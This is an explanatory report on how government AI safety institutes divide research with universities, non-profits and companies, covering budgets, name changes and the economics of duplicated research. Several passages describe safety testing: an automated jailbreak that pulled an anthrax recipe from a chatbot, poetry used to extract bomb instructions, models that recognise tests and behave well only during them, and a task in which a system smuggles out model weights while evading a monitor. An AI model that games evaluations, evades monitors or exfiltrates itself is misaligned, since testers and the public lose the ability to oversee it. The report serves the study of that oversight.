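# How government AI safety research is coordinated with academia, civil society and industry

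## Public AI safety bodies and the researchers around them

Public AI safety bodies are government-backed technical organisations that test advanced AI models (the trained systems behind chatbots and similar products) and study the risks they pose. Governments in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia have set up these bodies since 2023, many of them called "AI safety institutes". They joined an existing field in which AI companies test their own models before release, universities study how models fail, and non-profit groups do some of both while pressing governments and companies to act on the results.

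No one directs this field as a whole. Several organisations may test the same new model for the same danger, such as its usefulness to someone trying to make a pathogen, while a different danger goes unstudied because each assumed that another had it covered. Repeated tests take up the time of the few people who can do this work, but they may still be worthwhile, since a second team sometimes catches the first team's error. Coordination here means the arrangements through which these organisations decide who studies what and share models, findings and tools. Analysts raised concerns about repeated effort soon after the first institutes were set up. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed redundancy with existing institutions, such as the bodies that write technical standards, among the criticisms of the institute model.

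### What an evaluation is

Much of this work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs all three kinds, and a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 has an example of each.

To find out what models can do, staff had them attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. To find out what models tend to do, the institute studies whether they recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Such behaviour, if common, would weaken the results of every other test. In a third kind of test, staff attack the model's safeguards. Four staff members asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a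 custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. After a test like this, the institute passes its results to the company, which tries to repair the safeguards and reports back.

No single organisation is well placed to do everything these tests require. They require people who know how a network intrusion works and people who can judge whether an anthrax recipe is correct, and the company has to give testers access to its model before release if the results are to arrive in time.

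### Four groups of researchers

Governments hold restricted knowledge about whether a weapons recipe would work. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that some national-security evaluations may be open only to government bodies authorised to handle sensitive information. UK AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Public bodies also have a legal standing that outsiders lack, but the powers it gives them vary widely. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that can request information from developers and impose sanctions. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have no regulatory powers and depend on voluntary agreements with companies for early access to models. UK AISI's researchers do not learn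 how companies train the leading models, and the institute keeps much of its own research private.

University researchers can usually choose a question and publish the answer without a minister's or a company's consent. Universities also employ far more lawyers, psychologists, virologists and economists than an institute of a hundred people could. With this range of expertise, academics find attacks that a testing team might not think to try. For example, academics in Italy used poetry to get a model to provide bomb-related instructions. However, universities mostly lack access to unreleased models and the computing power to run large experiments.

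Civil society includes charities, campaign groups, think tanks and the non-profit laboratories that test models. Testers outside both government and the developer are called independent evaluators. Civil society organisations do not sell models or answer to ministers, and some work directly with people affected by AI systems. Their independence matters most when a public body comes under pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, but withheld their names to protect current staff. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, could by contrast call for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts under her own name. Non-profits do, however, depend chiefly on donors and, for early testing, on the goodwill of the companies.

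The companies have the models, the computing power and the records of how they trained each system. They can also outbid everyone else for staff. UK AISI pays up to £145,000 a year below its senior leadership, and many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The obvious weakness of company testing is that companies are judging their own work. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, said, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams working on safety controls, but outside researchers still regularly find dangerous gaps.

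People move between the groups and take their knowledge with them. Paul Christiano led model alignment at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at CAISI. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Such moves give governments expertise they could not otherwise afford, but they raise the doubts about impartiality that Araujo and colleagues also recorded.

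### From a taskforce to a set of institutes

Britain moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million in April 2023. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. He traced the idea to a Downing Street meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Japan followed in February 2024.

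Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave and describe each as a technical body inside government that works only on the safety of advanced AI and has no power to regulate. Other governments chose different designs. The EU put a safety unit inside its new regulator, Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, and France combined evaluation with a stronger interest in innovation. Several of these bodies work together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

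Both of the largest institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. The science department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, as Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, and it added a team on criminal misuse. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the change to mean an end to work on bias and free speech and a turn to cybersecurity and crime. That may well have been right about bias, but in May 2026 the institute's programme also still included chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of human behaviour, and how models act under test.

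On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a sharp ideological break, and the stated priorities did shift towards American competitiveness and inspecting foreign models for backdoors. The working methods changed less. CAISI stayed in NIST, and its tasks still included voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

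Its position has since become less settled. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that an executive order in late September directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The centre's NIST page now uses the resulting name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most writing about the centre uses CAISI.

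*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing is slightly too broad, because NIST has listed a guidance document from the centre, under its newest name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Other researchers have, however, lost access to the centre's assessments of particular models.

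UK AISI changed departments in 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up its previous department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported the ministerial statement of 21 July that set out the reorganisation. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, published the next day, assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Another government release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that takes in core Cabinet Office functions. Both documents describe the transfer in the future tense, so July 2026 is the date of the decision. The institute's official page now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office.

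Science and innovation policy moved to an enlarged business department, so the institute no longer shares a department with the officials responsible for British science, who matter to any arrangement with universities. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that spreading the old department's work across three others will make coordination much harder. That forecast dates from the month of the change, and the institute could gain influence from being close to the prime minister, which would offset some of the loss.

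### Budgets and staff

The British institute is by far the larger of the two. After the initial £100 million, the government pledged £240 million in its 2025 spending review, Pinsent Masons reported. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column, puts the annual budget at about £66 million. The budget should rise because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million in October, though the annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover.

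CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's July 2026 report *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before the House of Representatives would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

Estimates of the funding gap vary. Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one in November. The £66 million reported by Mint is roughly $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report, which supports the higher ratio. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, and CAISI had around a dozen in 2024. Transformer reported that the British institute has more than three times as many people as CAISI,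 which implies that CAISI had about thirty at most by mid-2026.

Figures for other countries are older, and most are one-off sums that cannot be compared directly with an annual budget. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found C$50 million for the Canadian institute, €46.5 million to set up the EU AI Office and $37 million to set up Singapore's centre in 2022. They found no clear figure for Japan or France.

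### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

With budgets of this size, it matters whether two bodies are doing the same thing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a legal duty since 2010 to look for exactly that, and between 2011 and 2014 it reported on 188 areas where the government could reduce or better manage such problems, save money or raise revenue. Its guide for analysts, GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), sets out three terms:

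- Fragmentation: more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service.
- Overlap: several agencies or programmes have similar goals, use similar activities to reach them, or serve similar beneficiaries.
- Duplication: two or more agencies or programmes carry out the same activities, or provide the same services, for the same beneficiaries.

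GAO treats these as points on a continuum, because the first two can be early signs of the third. Its guide accepts that having several bodies work on a large or complex task may be appropriate or even beneficial. GAO wrote the guide for federal programmes, but it also allows for comparisons between public and private ones, which AI safety research needs. This report adds "gap" to GAO's three terms, meaning a question that matters for safety but that no body is adequately working on.

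Biological-risk testing in Britain, with a few invented details, shows how the four differ. UK AISI tests whether models will help someone make a biological weapon. In October 2026 the government also announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The two bodies share a broad area of national need, which meets half of GAO's definition of fragmentation. The other half would be met if, for instance, both were recruiting separately from one small pool of security-cleared biologists whom they could share. It is too early to tell, since Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge.

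UK AISI's staff try to extract an anthrax recipe from AI models. If a company's safety team tries the same with its own model, their work overlaps. The goal and much of the method are alike, but the company can see how it trained the model and can change it, while the institute can check the answer against restricted knowledge and brief the security services. Work would be duplicated if two public bodies asked the same model the same questions, with the same access, and sent the results to the same officials. If all these teams judged the model's written answers, but none tested whether an untrained person could follow them in a laboratory, there would still be a gap in the research.

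GAO warns that how an analyst sorts the work, whether by goal, beneficiary, budget or another method, affects how much overlap the analyst finds. An analyst who sorts by hazard will see the institute, the lab and the company as doing similar work, while one who sorts by who uses the findings will see them serving security officials, public-health authorities and product engineers. Neither method will reveal the missing laboratory study, because a review of existing programmes does not include work that nobody has started. To find a gap, an analyst has to begin with a list of dangers and ask who is working on each.

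## When doing the same research twice is wasteful and when it is useful

Several teams usually work on some AI dangers while none work on others. Moving a team to a danger that nobody is working on often helps, but teams can have good reasons to work on the same question. When nobody knows which method will succeed, several teams trying different methods are more likely to find one that does. A second team can also check the first team's answer when a mistake would be dangerous. Economists and philosophers of science have studied both situations, mostly with examples from aircraft, chemistry and commercial research.

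### Several teams looking for one answer

In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, published an example in which the US Air Force wants to develop a new fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives the numbers. The air force has several possible designs, but it cannot tell whether a design will be easy to develop until it builds and flies a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of turning out well and needing another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

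With one prototype, the air force should expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. With two at once, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the wait to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average in later development. A third prototype shortens the wait further but raises the total cost. Nelson found that three was the best number if each month of delay cost $1 million. He concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

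That conclusion has conditions. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, the best alternative is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Early work on AI testing methods probably meets these conditions, since a small team can try a new method for much less than the cost of a full testing programme. Laboratory studies in which untrained people try to follow a model's instructions meet them less well, because most of the money goes on the study itself.

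Scherer also notes that Nelson compared building one prototype only with building several at the same time. The air force could instead build one, drop it if the design is poor, and try another. If it reached a third, it would develop that one whatever the result. This costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to save time, and Scherer finds that it is worth more when the result is valuable and when any single attempt will probably fail.

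### Why teams crowd into one approach

Nelson's air force could decide which designs to build, but institutes, universities and companies mostly choose their own research. The outcome can be worse than if one body decided for all of them, even if every choice is sensible. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates this with an imaginary community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

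An example with invented figures illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose that four teams want a reliable way to tell whether an AI model has recognised that it is being tested. The two possible approaches are to examine the model's internal workings (A) and to compare its behaviour across many realistic situations (B). A has a 0.5 probability of being workable and B has a 0.3 probability, independently of each other. If an approach is workable, each team using it succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the other teams. If it is not workable, every team using it fails.

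A team's own chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on B. If each of the four teams looks only at its own chance, all four will choose A. But the chance that at least one of *n* teams on A succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ). The first team adds 0.40 to this chance, the second 0.08, the third 0.016 and the fourth about 0.003. The total cannot exceed 0.5 however many teams join, because half the time A does not work at all.

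| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.617 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.630 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.579 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.300 |

Moving one team from A to B raises the chance of success by almost 12 percentage points, although that team's own chance falls from 40% to 24%. Moving a second team adds just over one more percentage point.

Kitcher derives a general rule from a curve of the same shape. He writes the chance that *n* workers succeed with a method as *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. To simplify the algebra, he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. A community of *N* workers should split between the methods whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. It should therefore split if it is large, if the methods respond quickly to effort, or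 if their chances of success are fairly close. In the example, where *k* is about 1.6, the difference in logarithms is 0.5 and *kN* is 6.4, so the case for splitting is strong.

### What credit for being first does

Ambition can help with this problem. Kitcher imagines a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all four teams are on A, each has a chance of 0.499 ÷ 4 = 0.125. A team that moves to B alone has 0.24, so one will move. The three left on A then have 0.165 each, and a second team moving to B would have only 0.144. The teams therefore settle with three on A and one on B, which is much better than all four on A.

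Scientists compete for credit. Under what philosophers call the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets nearly all of it, even if others were close behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

The competing teams still stop short of the best division, which is two teams on each approach. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, explain why. Society benefits equally whichever team solves the problem, but each team would rather win alone than have a rival succeed too. When a team moves to a different approach, it becomes more likely that one team succeeds where another fails. Everyone benefits from this, but the team that moves gets no reward for it. In the example, a second team moving to B would raise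 the overall chance of success from 0.617 to 0.630 but lower its own chance of winning the prize.

Dasgupta and Maskin model two rival research units, each choosing from a range of projects in which similar ones tend to succeed or fail together. If the winner takes everything, the rivals choose projects that are too alike. The same holds in a version where success is all or nothing and the winner need not capture the whole social benefit. They call the conclusion tentative, but end by saying that academics work on projects "which are far too similar". Their result is compatible with Kitcher's because he compares prize-seekers with scientists who ignore what others are doing, while they compare prize-seekers with the best possible division of labour.

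According to *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, uncertainty justifies some duplication of research, but competing firms may duplicate too much because too many of them enter the field.

Public institutes probably compete less for prizes than universities do. This may make them more willing to check old results, but it also removes one incentive to try neglected approaches. If staff at several institutes read the same papers and agree on the most promising method, they could all choose it, as the chemists all chose crystallography. Someone would then have to assign researchers to the less promising method.

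Assigning a neglected question to one team may not be enough. Kitcher considers a case in which a method achieves little until a critical mass of people work on it. A single scientist who leaves the popular method then gains nothing, so a large community can stay with that method even if all its members want the prize for solving the problem. His remedy is for several people to switch together, as when a laboratory director changes direction and the graduate students follow. A public funder can have the same effect by paying several groups to start on a neglected question at once.

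### A second team as a check

These arguments do not cover repeating research to check it. Dasgupta and Maskin say that making the same discovery a second time adds no value, but in a footnote they exclude independent confirmation, which they call "a different matter altogether". Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when somebody finds it, which is often not true of tests of AI models. If testers report that a model will not help someone make a weapon, they may have missed a prompt that works, and their report would not reveal the mistake.

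Replication, deliberately repeating a study or test to check its result, is the usual remedy. But giving researchers credit for being first discourages it, as *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) argues against Kitcher and Strevens. A successful replication earns little credit because the result is no longer new, and a failed one is hard to publish. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people remembered words better if they practised them after the memory test. When another group failed to reproduce this in three laboratories, the journal that had published Bem's study rejected the group's paper because it did not accept direct replications.

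The studies that Romero collects suggest that this does real damage. Direct replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences, and in psychology the original team usually does them. One large project could reproduce only about 39% of the published psychology findings it tested. The biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce 11% of 53 landmark papers on cancer, and other scientists had cited the papers it could not reproduce about as often as the ones it could. These figures come from fields with different methods, so we cannot use them to estimate how many AI evaluations are wrong. But they weaken the argument that users of a result will find its errors in time. A public body that pays for replications can give researchers a reason to do them.

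Romero distinguishes a direct replication, which keeps everything that is supposed to have caused the result, from a conceptual one, which changes part of the design. A direct replication is good at exposing luck, careless work and fraud. However, if both teams use the same badly calibrated instrument, they can agree on a false result. Changing the design avoids that problem, but if the results differ, it is hard to know whether the original team made a mistake or the new design caused the difference.

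### When two testers make the same mistake

A second tester helps less when both testers tend to make the same errors. Suppose two testers each miss a danger in 20% of the models that have it. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of those models, so adding the second tester removes four-fifths of the misses.

Now suppose that half of each tester's misses come from one shared cause, which makes both fail in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each must fail independently about 11% of the time to keep its overall rate at 20%. Both therefore miss the danger in about 11% of cases (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 × 0.11). The second tester now removes less than half of the misses. A third tester with the same weakness would lower the rate to just over 10%, and adding more such testers could not bring it below 10%.

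Different AI testers could make the same errors for several reasons. They may use the same public test questions, or the same software with the same scoring fault. A company may give them all a version of the model that differs from the one it later releases. Most seriously, a model could mislead every tester whose tests it recognises by behaving well during them. National institutes that run joint tests face a version of this problem, because shared tools make their results easier to compare but also expose them all to any fault in the tools.

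A second tester is most useful when its methods, access or staff differ from those of the first, which is the practical difference between overlap and duplication. A company and an institute that both try to extract an anthrax recipe from a model are partial checks on each other because they differ in these ways. Two teams running the same script with the same access mostly protect against mistakes in running it.

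The two testers also need a rule for what happens when they disagree. The 4% figure assumes that officials act on a warning from either one. If officials act only when both report the danger, they will miss it in 36% of cases with independent errors, which is worse than having one tester. But acting on every warning will lead to more false alarms than having one tester. Someone with authority has to decide whether missed dangers or false alarms matter more, preferably before the results arrive.

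### What the models leave out

Everyone in the four-team example knows that A has a 0.5 chance of being workable and B has 0.3, but real researchers have only rough impressions, which can be badly wrong. Scherer recounts that when the United States began work on the atomic bomb, defence authorities supported five ways of producing the fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Experts changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered the centrifuge one of the best, but by November 1942 the authorities had cancelled its production plant.

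Kitcher replies that his probabilities merely tidy up judgements that scientists already make, such as the sense that too many people are using a method. This reasonably defends the general idea, but his results depend on the details. According to Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he and Ryan Muldoon found that Kitcher's and Strevens's results no longer hold when two key assumptions are weakened slightly. Their 2009 paper *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* simulates research as exploration of unknown territory. In many kinds of research, the best results came from a mixture of followers and mavericks, who avoid approaches that others have tried, partly because the mavericks led the followers to achieve more.

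Uncertainty about the probabilities strengthens the case for an even split in the four-team example. If the teams have ranked the approaches wrongly, and A's probability is really 0.3 and B's is 0.5, two teams on each still give a 0.630 chance of success. Three on A and one on B give only 0.579, and four on A give 0.300. The even split therefore helps when the ranking is wrong, without lowering the chance of success when it is right. If the difference between the approaches were large enough, however, an even split would lower the chance of success when the ranking is right.

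Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. The scientists in Kitcher's model can see how many others are using each method before they choose. Institutes and companies do not publish everything, so a team may not know that many others are already using its method. Unpublished failures are especially wasteful. If an institute abandons a method and tells nobody, other teams may spend months reaching the same dead end. Dasgupta and Maskin note that historians rarely record failed attempts, so the number of repeated discoveries understates how much effort people have repeated. Scherer's cheaper plan of trying methods one after another also relies on each team learning how the last attempt went. Some secrecy does help with checking, because testers who have not seen each other's work are less likely to copy its mistakes.

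Coordination also takes time. The people who have to meet, agree on who does what and negotiate access are often the same few experts who would otherwise be running tests. In the four-team example, avoiding having all four teams on A would be worth a lot of effort. But going from three and one to two and two gains just over one percentage point, and a few months of negotiation could easily outweigh that gain. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is best if the advantages of scale are greater than those of variety, as they might be where every team would need its own secure laboratory.

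Deadlines do not fit the models well either. Nelson assigns the same $1 million cost to each month of delay, and Scherer prefers to count the benefits lost while the project is unfinished. Neither approach describes testing before an AI model's release, where a day's delay may do no harm until the release date and then do a great deal, because the company can no longer repair its safeguards before the public has the model. A fixed date may also leave testers no time to work one after another, so parallel checks may be the only option. It also leaves little time to agree on how to divide the work, which is a reason to agree before a particular model arrives.

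### Redundancy as a line of defence

Araujo and colleagues argue that redundancy between institutions need not be bad, because it often provides additional lines of defence. Other agencies may have their own AI experts, but an institute can add specialist knowledge or help them train staff. International standards bodies were already preparing to cover AI, and institutes could speed up that work by adding people who do only that. The argument is strongest where the bodies would fail for different reasons, as with the two independent testers. It is much weaker for several institutes that use the same method and have the same access.

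The main objection, also from Araujo and colleagues, is that responsibility may become diffuse and bureaucracy excessive when institutes take on work that established international organisations could do, such as setting standards or running research projects between governments. Each body can then assume that another will act. Araujo and colleagues also expect diminishing returns if more and more countries set up institutes that all do general evaluations.

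Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001 could make the facilities less secure. An addition meant as protection can bring a fault that defeats the whole system, which is called a common-mode error. For example, a new guard might help the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to cover for them, and managers who feel safer may take larger risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for the first two of these arguments. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the system less efficient and worsened the effect of those errors.

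All three problems have plausible counterparts in AI testing. Every organisation with access to an unreleased model or a working anthrax recipe is another place it could leak from. A tester may search less thoroughly if it knows that two others are examining the same model, which would raise its miss rate above 20%. A company may release a model sooner because a government institute has looked at it, even if the institute had only a few days. These are reasons to limit who holds the most dangerous material and to make each tester answerable for its own result. They are weaker objections to a second team that works from public information.

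Specialisation is one way to reduce repeated work. Araujo and colleagues suggest that countries important to the semiconductor supply chain, such as Japan and the Netherlands, could study the governance of computing power, while countries with many AI researchers, such as Britain and Canada, could concentrate on research and development. They warn that a research institute and a regulator may not be able to exchange information about a model freely. Specialisation is also risky if it leaves only one body testing for each danger. In the two-tester example, the miss rate would then rise from 4% or 11% back to 20%.

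## How a public institute decides what to research itself

Before public bodies can divide work among themselves, each has to decide what its own staff will do. A detailed public example is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which UK AISI wrote in 2025 and describes as a snapshot of its priorities. The institute says that it draws on several factors when choosing research areas, and it names three:

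- Severity: the risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security.
- Dependence on advanced AI: the most capable models make the risk particularly worse.
- Government advantage: a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver solutions to the risk.

An AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid meets all three criteria. It could harm millions of people, it takes skills that weaker models lack, and the institute can ask the security services which attacks worry them and give its findings to the people who defend the grid. Bias in software that sorts job applications meets only the first. It can do widespread harm, but much simpler software has the same fault, and universities already have the lawyers and statisticians to study it.

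The rule is loose, because UK AISI does not say how it weighs the factors or whether a risk has to meet all of them. For example, it is exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material made with AI, including with openly available models. This harm is grave, but it does not obviously depend on the most advanced AI. The institute also describes its chosen risks as ones that "governments have a role in addressing". That is a much weaker condition than government advantage, because governments have some role in addressing almost every serious risk but are the best researchers of only a few.

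The rule's more important omission is neglect, meaning how little work others are doing on a question. In the earlier example of four teams and two approaches, the fourth team on the popular approach added almost nothing, however much the answer mattered. Ignoring neglect will also lead different countries' institutes to the same subjects. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists a cyber team and a chemical and biological team at CAISI, and the British rule is clearest on these subjects. Some of that overlap is useful, because each government holds secrets the other may lack. But the rule doesn't help either institute judge when a subject has enough teams.

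### Where the case for government is strong

The table applies the three factors to seven areas of the British agenda. The ratings are rough judgements, not UK AISI's own.

| Area | Severity | Dependence on advanced AI | Government advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use science | High | High | Strong |
| Cyber misuse | High | High | Strong for choosing scenarios, weaker for routine tests |
| Autonomous systems | High, but uncertain | High | Moderate, mostly through access to companies |
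| Safeguards | High | Moderate | Moderate, mostly through access to companies |
| Criminal misuse | Varies by crime | Low to moderate | Strong for police knowledge, weak for testing |
| Human influence | Uncertain | Moderate | Weak |
| Societal resilience | Uncertain | Low to moderate | Weak, except where officials hold the data |

The government's advantage is clearest in dual-use science, which is research that could help people cure diseases or make weapons. This is because the government has both the restricted knowledge needed to check a model's answers and secure places to store those answers.

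In research on cyber misuse, the AI Security Institute's advantage over universities lies mostly in the first step, when it identifies dangerous scenarios with government security experts. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do in each scenario and builds tests of those abilities. By 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests. Because such tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model, teams of cyber and AI specialists also probe models by hand. A university could write many of the automated tests and run a study the institute was planning, which would compare how well less skilled people complete cyber tasks with an AI model and with only the internet. But a university would find it much harder to know which attacks matter most, because the security agencies hold part of the evidence.

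The same split appears in research on criminal misuse. UK AISI and other parts of government wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. The institute reworded the questions to make a larger set, put them to several models, and used another model to grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A computer science department could do nearly all of this. The institute acknowledges that the test measures only whether a model complies with a single written request. The test therefore can't show whether the reply would help a real criminal. The Home Office and the police can help answer that, because they know how people commit these crimes now.

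Work on autonomous systems depends less on state secrets. UK AISI built a set of 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the system tries to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by another model. The institute also planned to test whether AI systems could weaken the security of a developer's own code. Testers need to know how the companies' systems work to make such tests realistic, but an independent evaluator with the same access could run them too.

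Access also explains much of the institute's advantage in safeguards research. It tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers. It also published AgentHarm, a set of tests for whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, at a leading academic conference in 2025, but academics could have done much of that work. UK AISI kept some of the tasks private for testing models before release, which is a more distinctive role for a public body.

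The case for UK AISI doing the research itself is weakest for human influence and societal resilience. To study deception, the institute designed a game in which a detective chats with another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. A chatbot can play either part. The institute also surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans. University psychologists routinely run studies like these. For societal resilience, the institute planned interviews, case studies and field observations of how people and businesses use AI, which are standard methods in social science. Its list of risks included economic instability from changes in the labour market. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government is now setting up an AI Economics Institute to analyse AI's economic effects, which further weakens the case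 for UK AISI to cover that risk.

The institute still has good reasons to do some of this work itself. Staff who have run persuasion experiments can better judge other people's, and UK AISI planned to use what it learned in its work on cyberattacks that rely on tricking employees. A university may also take too long to approve and staff a study if a company will release its model in a few weeks. These reasons justify keeping a small team, but not doing most of the country's research on persuasion.

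The agenda's theoretical work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is harder to justify. UK AISI uses complexity theory and game theory to look for guarantees that a very capable system would be honest. The risk is severe and depends on advanced AI, but government has no special advantage here, since a mathematics department could do the proofs and the institute also funds outside researchers to work on such problems. A public body would still have a good reason to take up these questions if few others were working on them.

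UK AISI also has a team that checks the quality of measurements made by the institute and by other organisations. An internal team can see unpublished data, but it has the same employer as the testers it checks and may share their assumptions. University statisticians would be more independent but would see less of the data, so it makes sense to use both.

### What ministers decide

The selection rule doesn't determine all of UK AISI's research, because the institute is part of government and ministers can tell it what to do. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, explained the institute's change of name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that he had ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, set up the criminal misuse team, and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

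Kyle did say in his letter who would cover bias. His department ran a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and it worked on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Telling others who covers a subject is good practice when a body drops it. But the government broke up the department in July 2026, and its fact sheet on the changes mentions neither programme. The work may well continue in another department, but a researcher who relied on Kyle's letter would now have to find out which one.

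### British boundaries

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is independent of government. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, Clark (2025), a minister in the science department, answered a July 2025 parliamentary question about how the Turing's remit differed from UK AISI's. She said that UK AISI researches the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce them, while the Turing does research, helps train people and informs public debate.

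Clark called the two institutes' work complementary. But she also said that the science secretary had proposed moving the Turing towards national security, defence and sovereignty, and that the Turing was handling the change internally. UK AISI had taken a name that stressed security five months earlier. Her answer leaves unclear which institute should study a topic that both want to pursue, such as how AI agents might attack a defence contractor.

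The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership between government, universities and industry that began in November 2024. Plexal, one of its members, says the others include the Turing, Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast and the intelligence agencies. Plexal defines AI security as defending AI systems from adversaries who want to disrupt them or steal data. That suggests a clear division of work, with UK AISI responsible for protecting people from AI systems.

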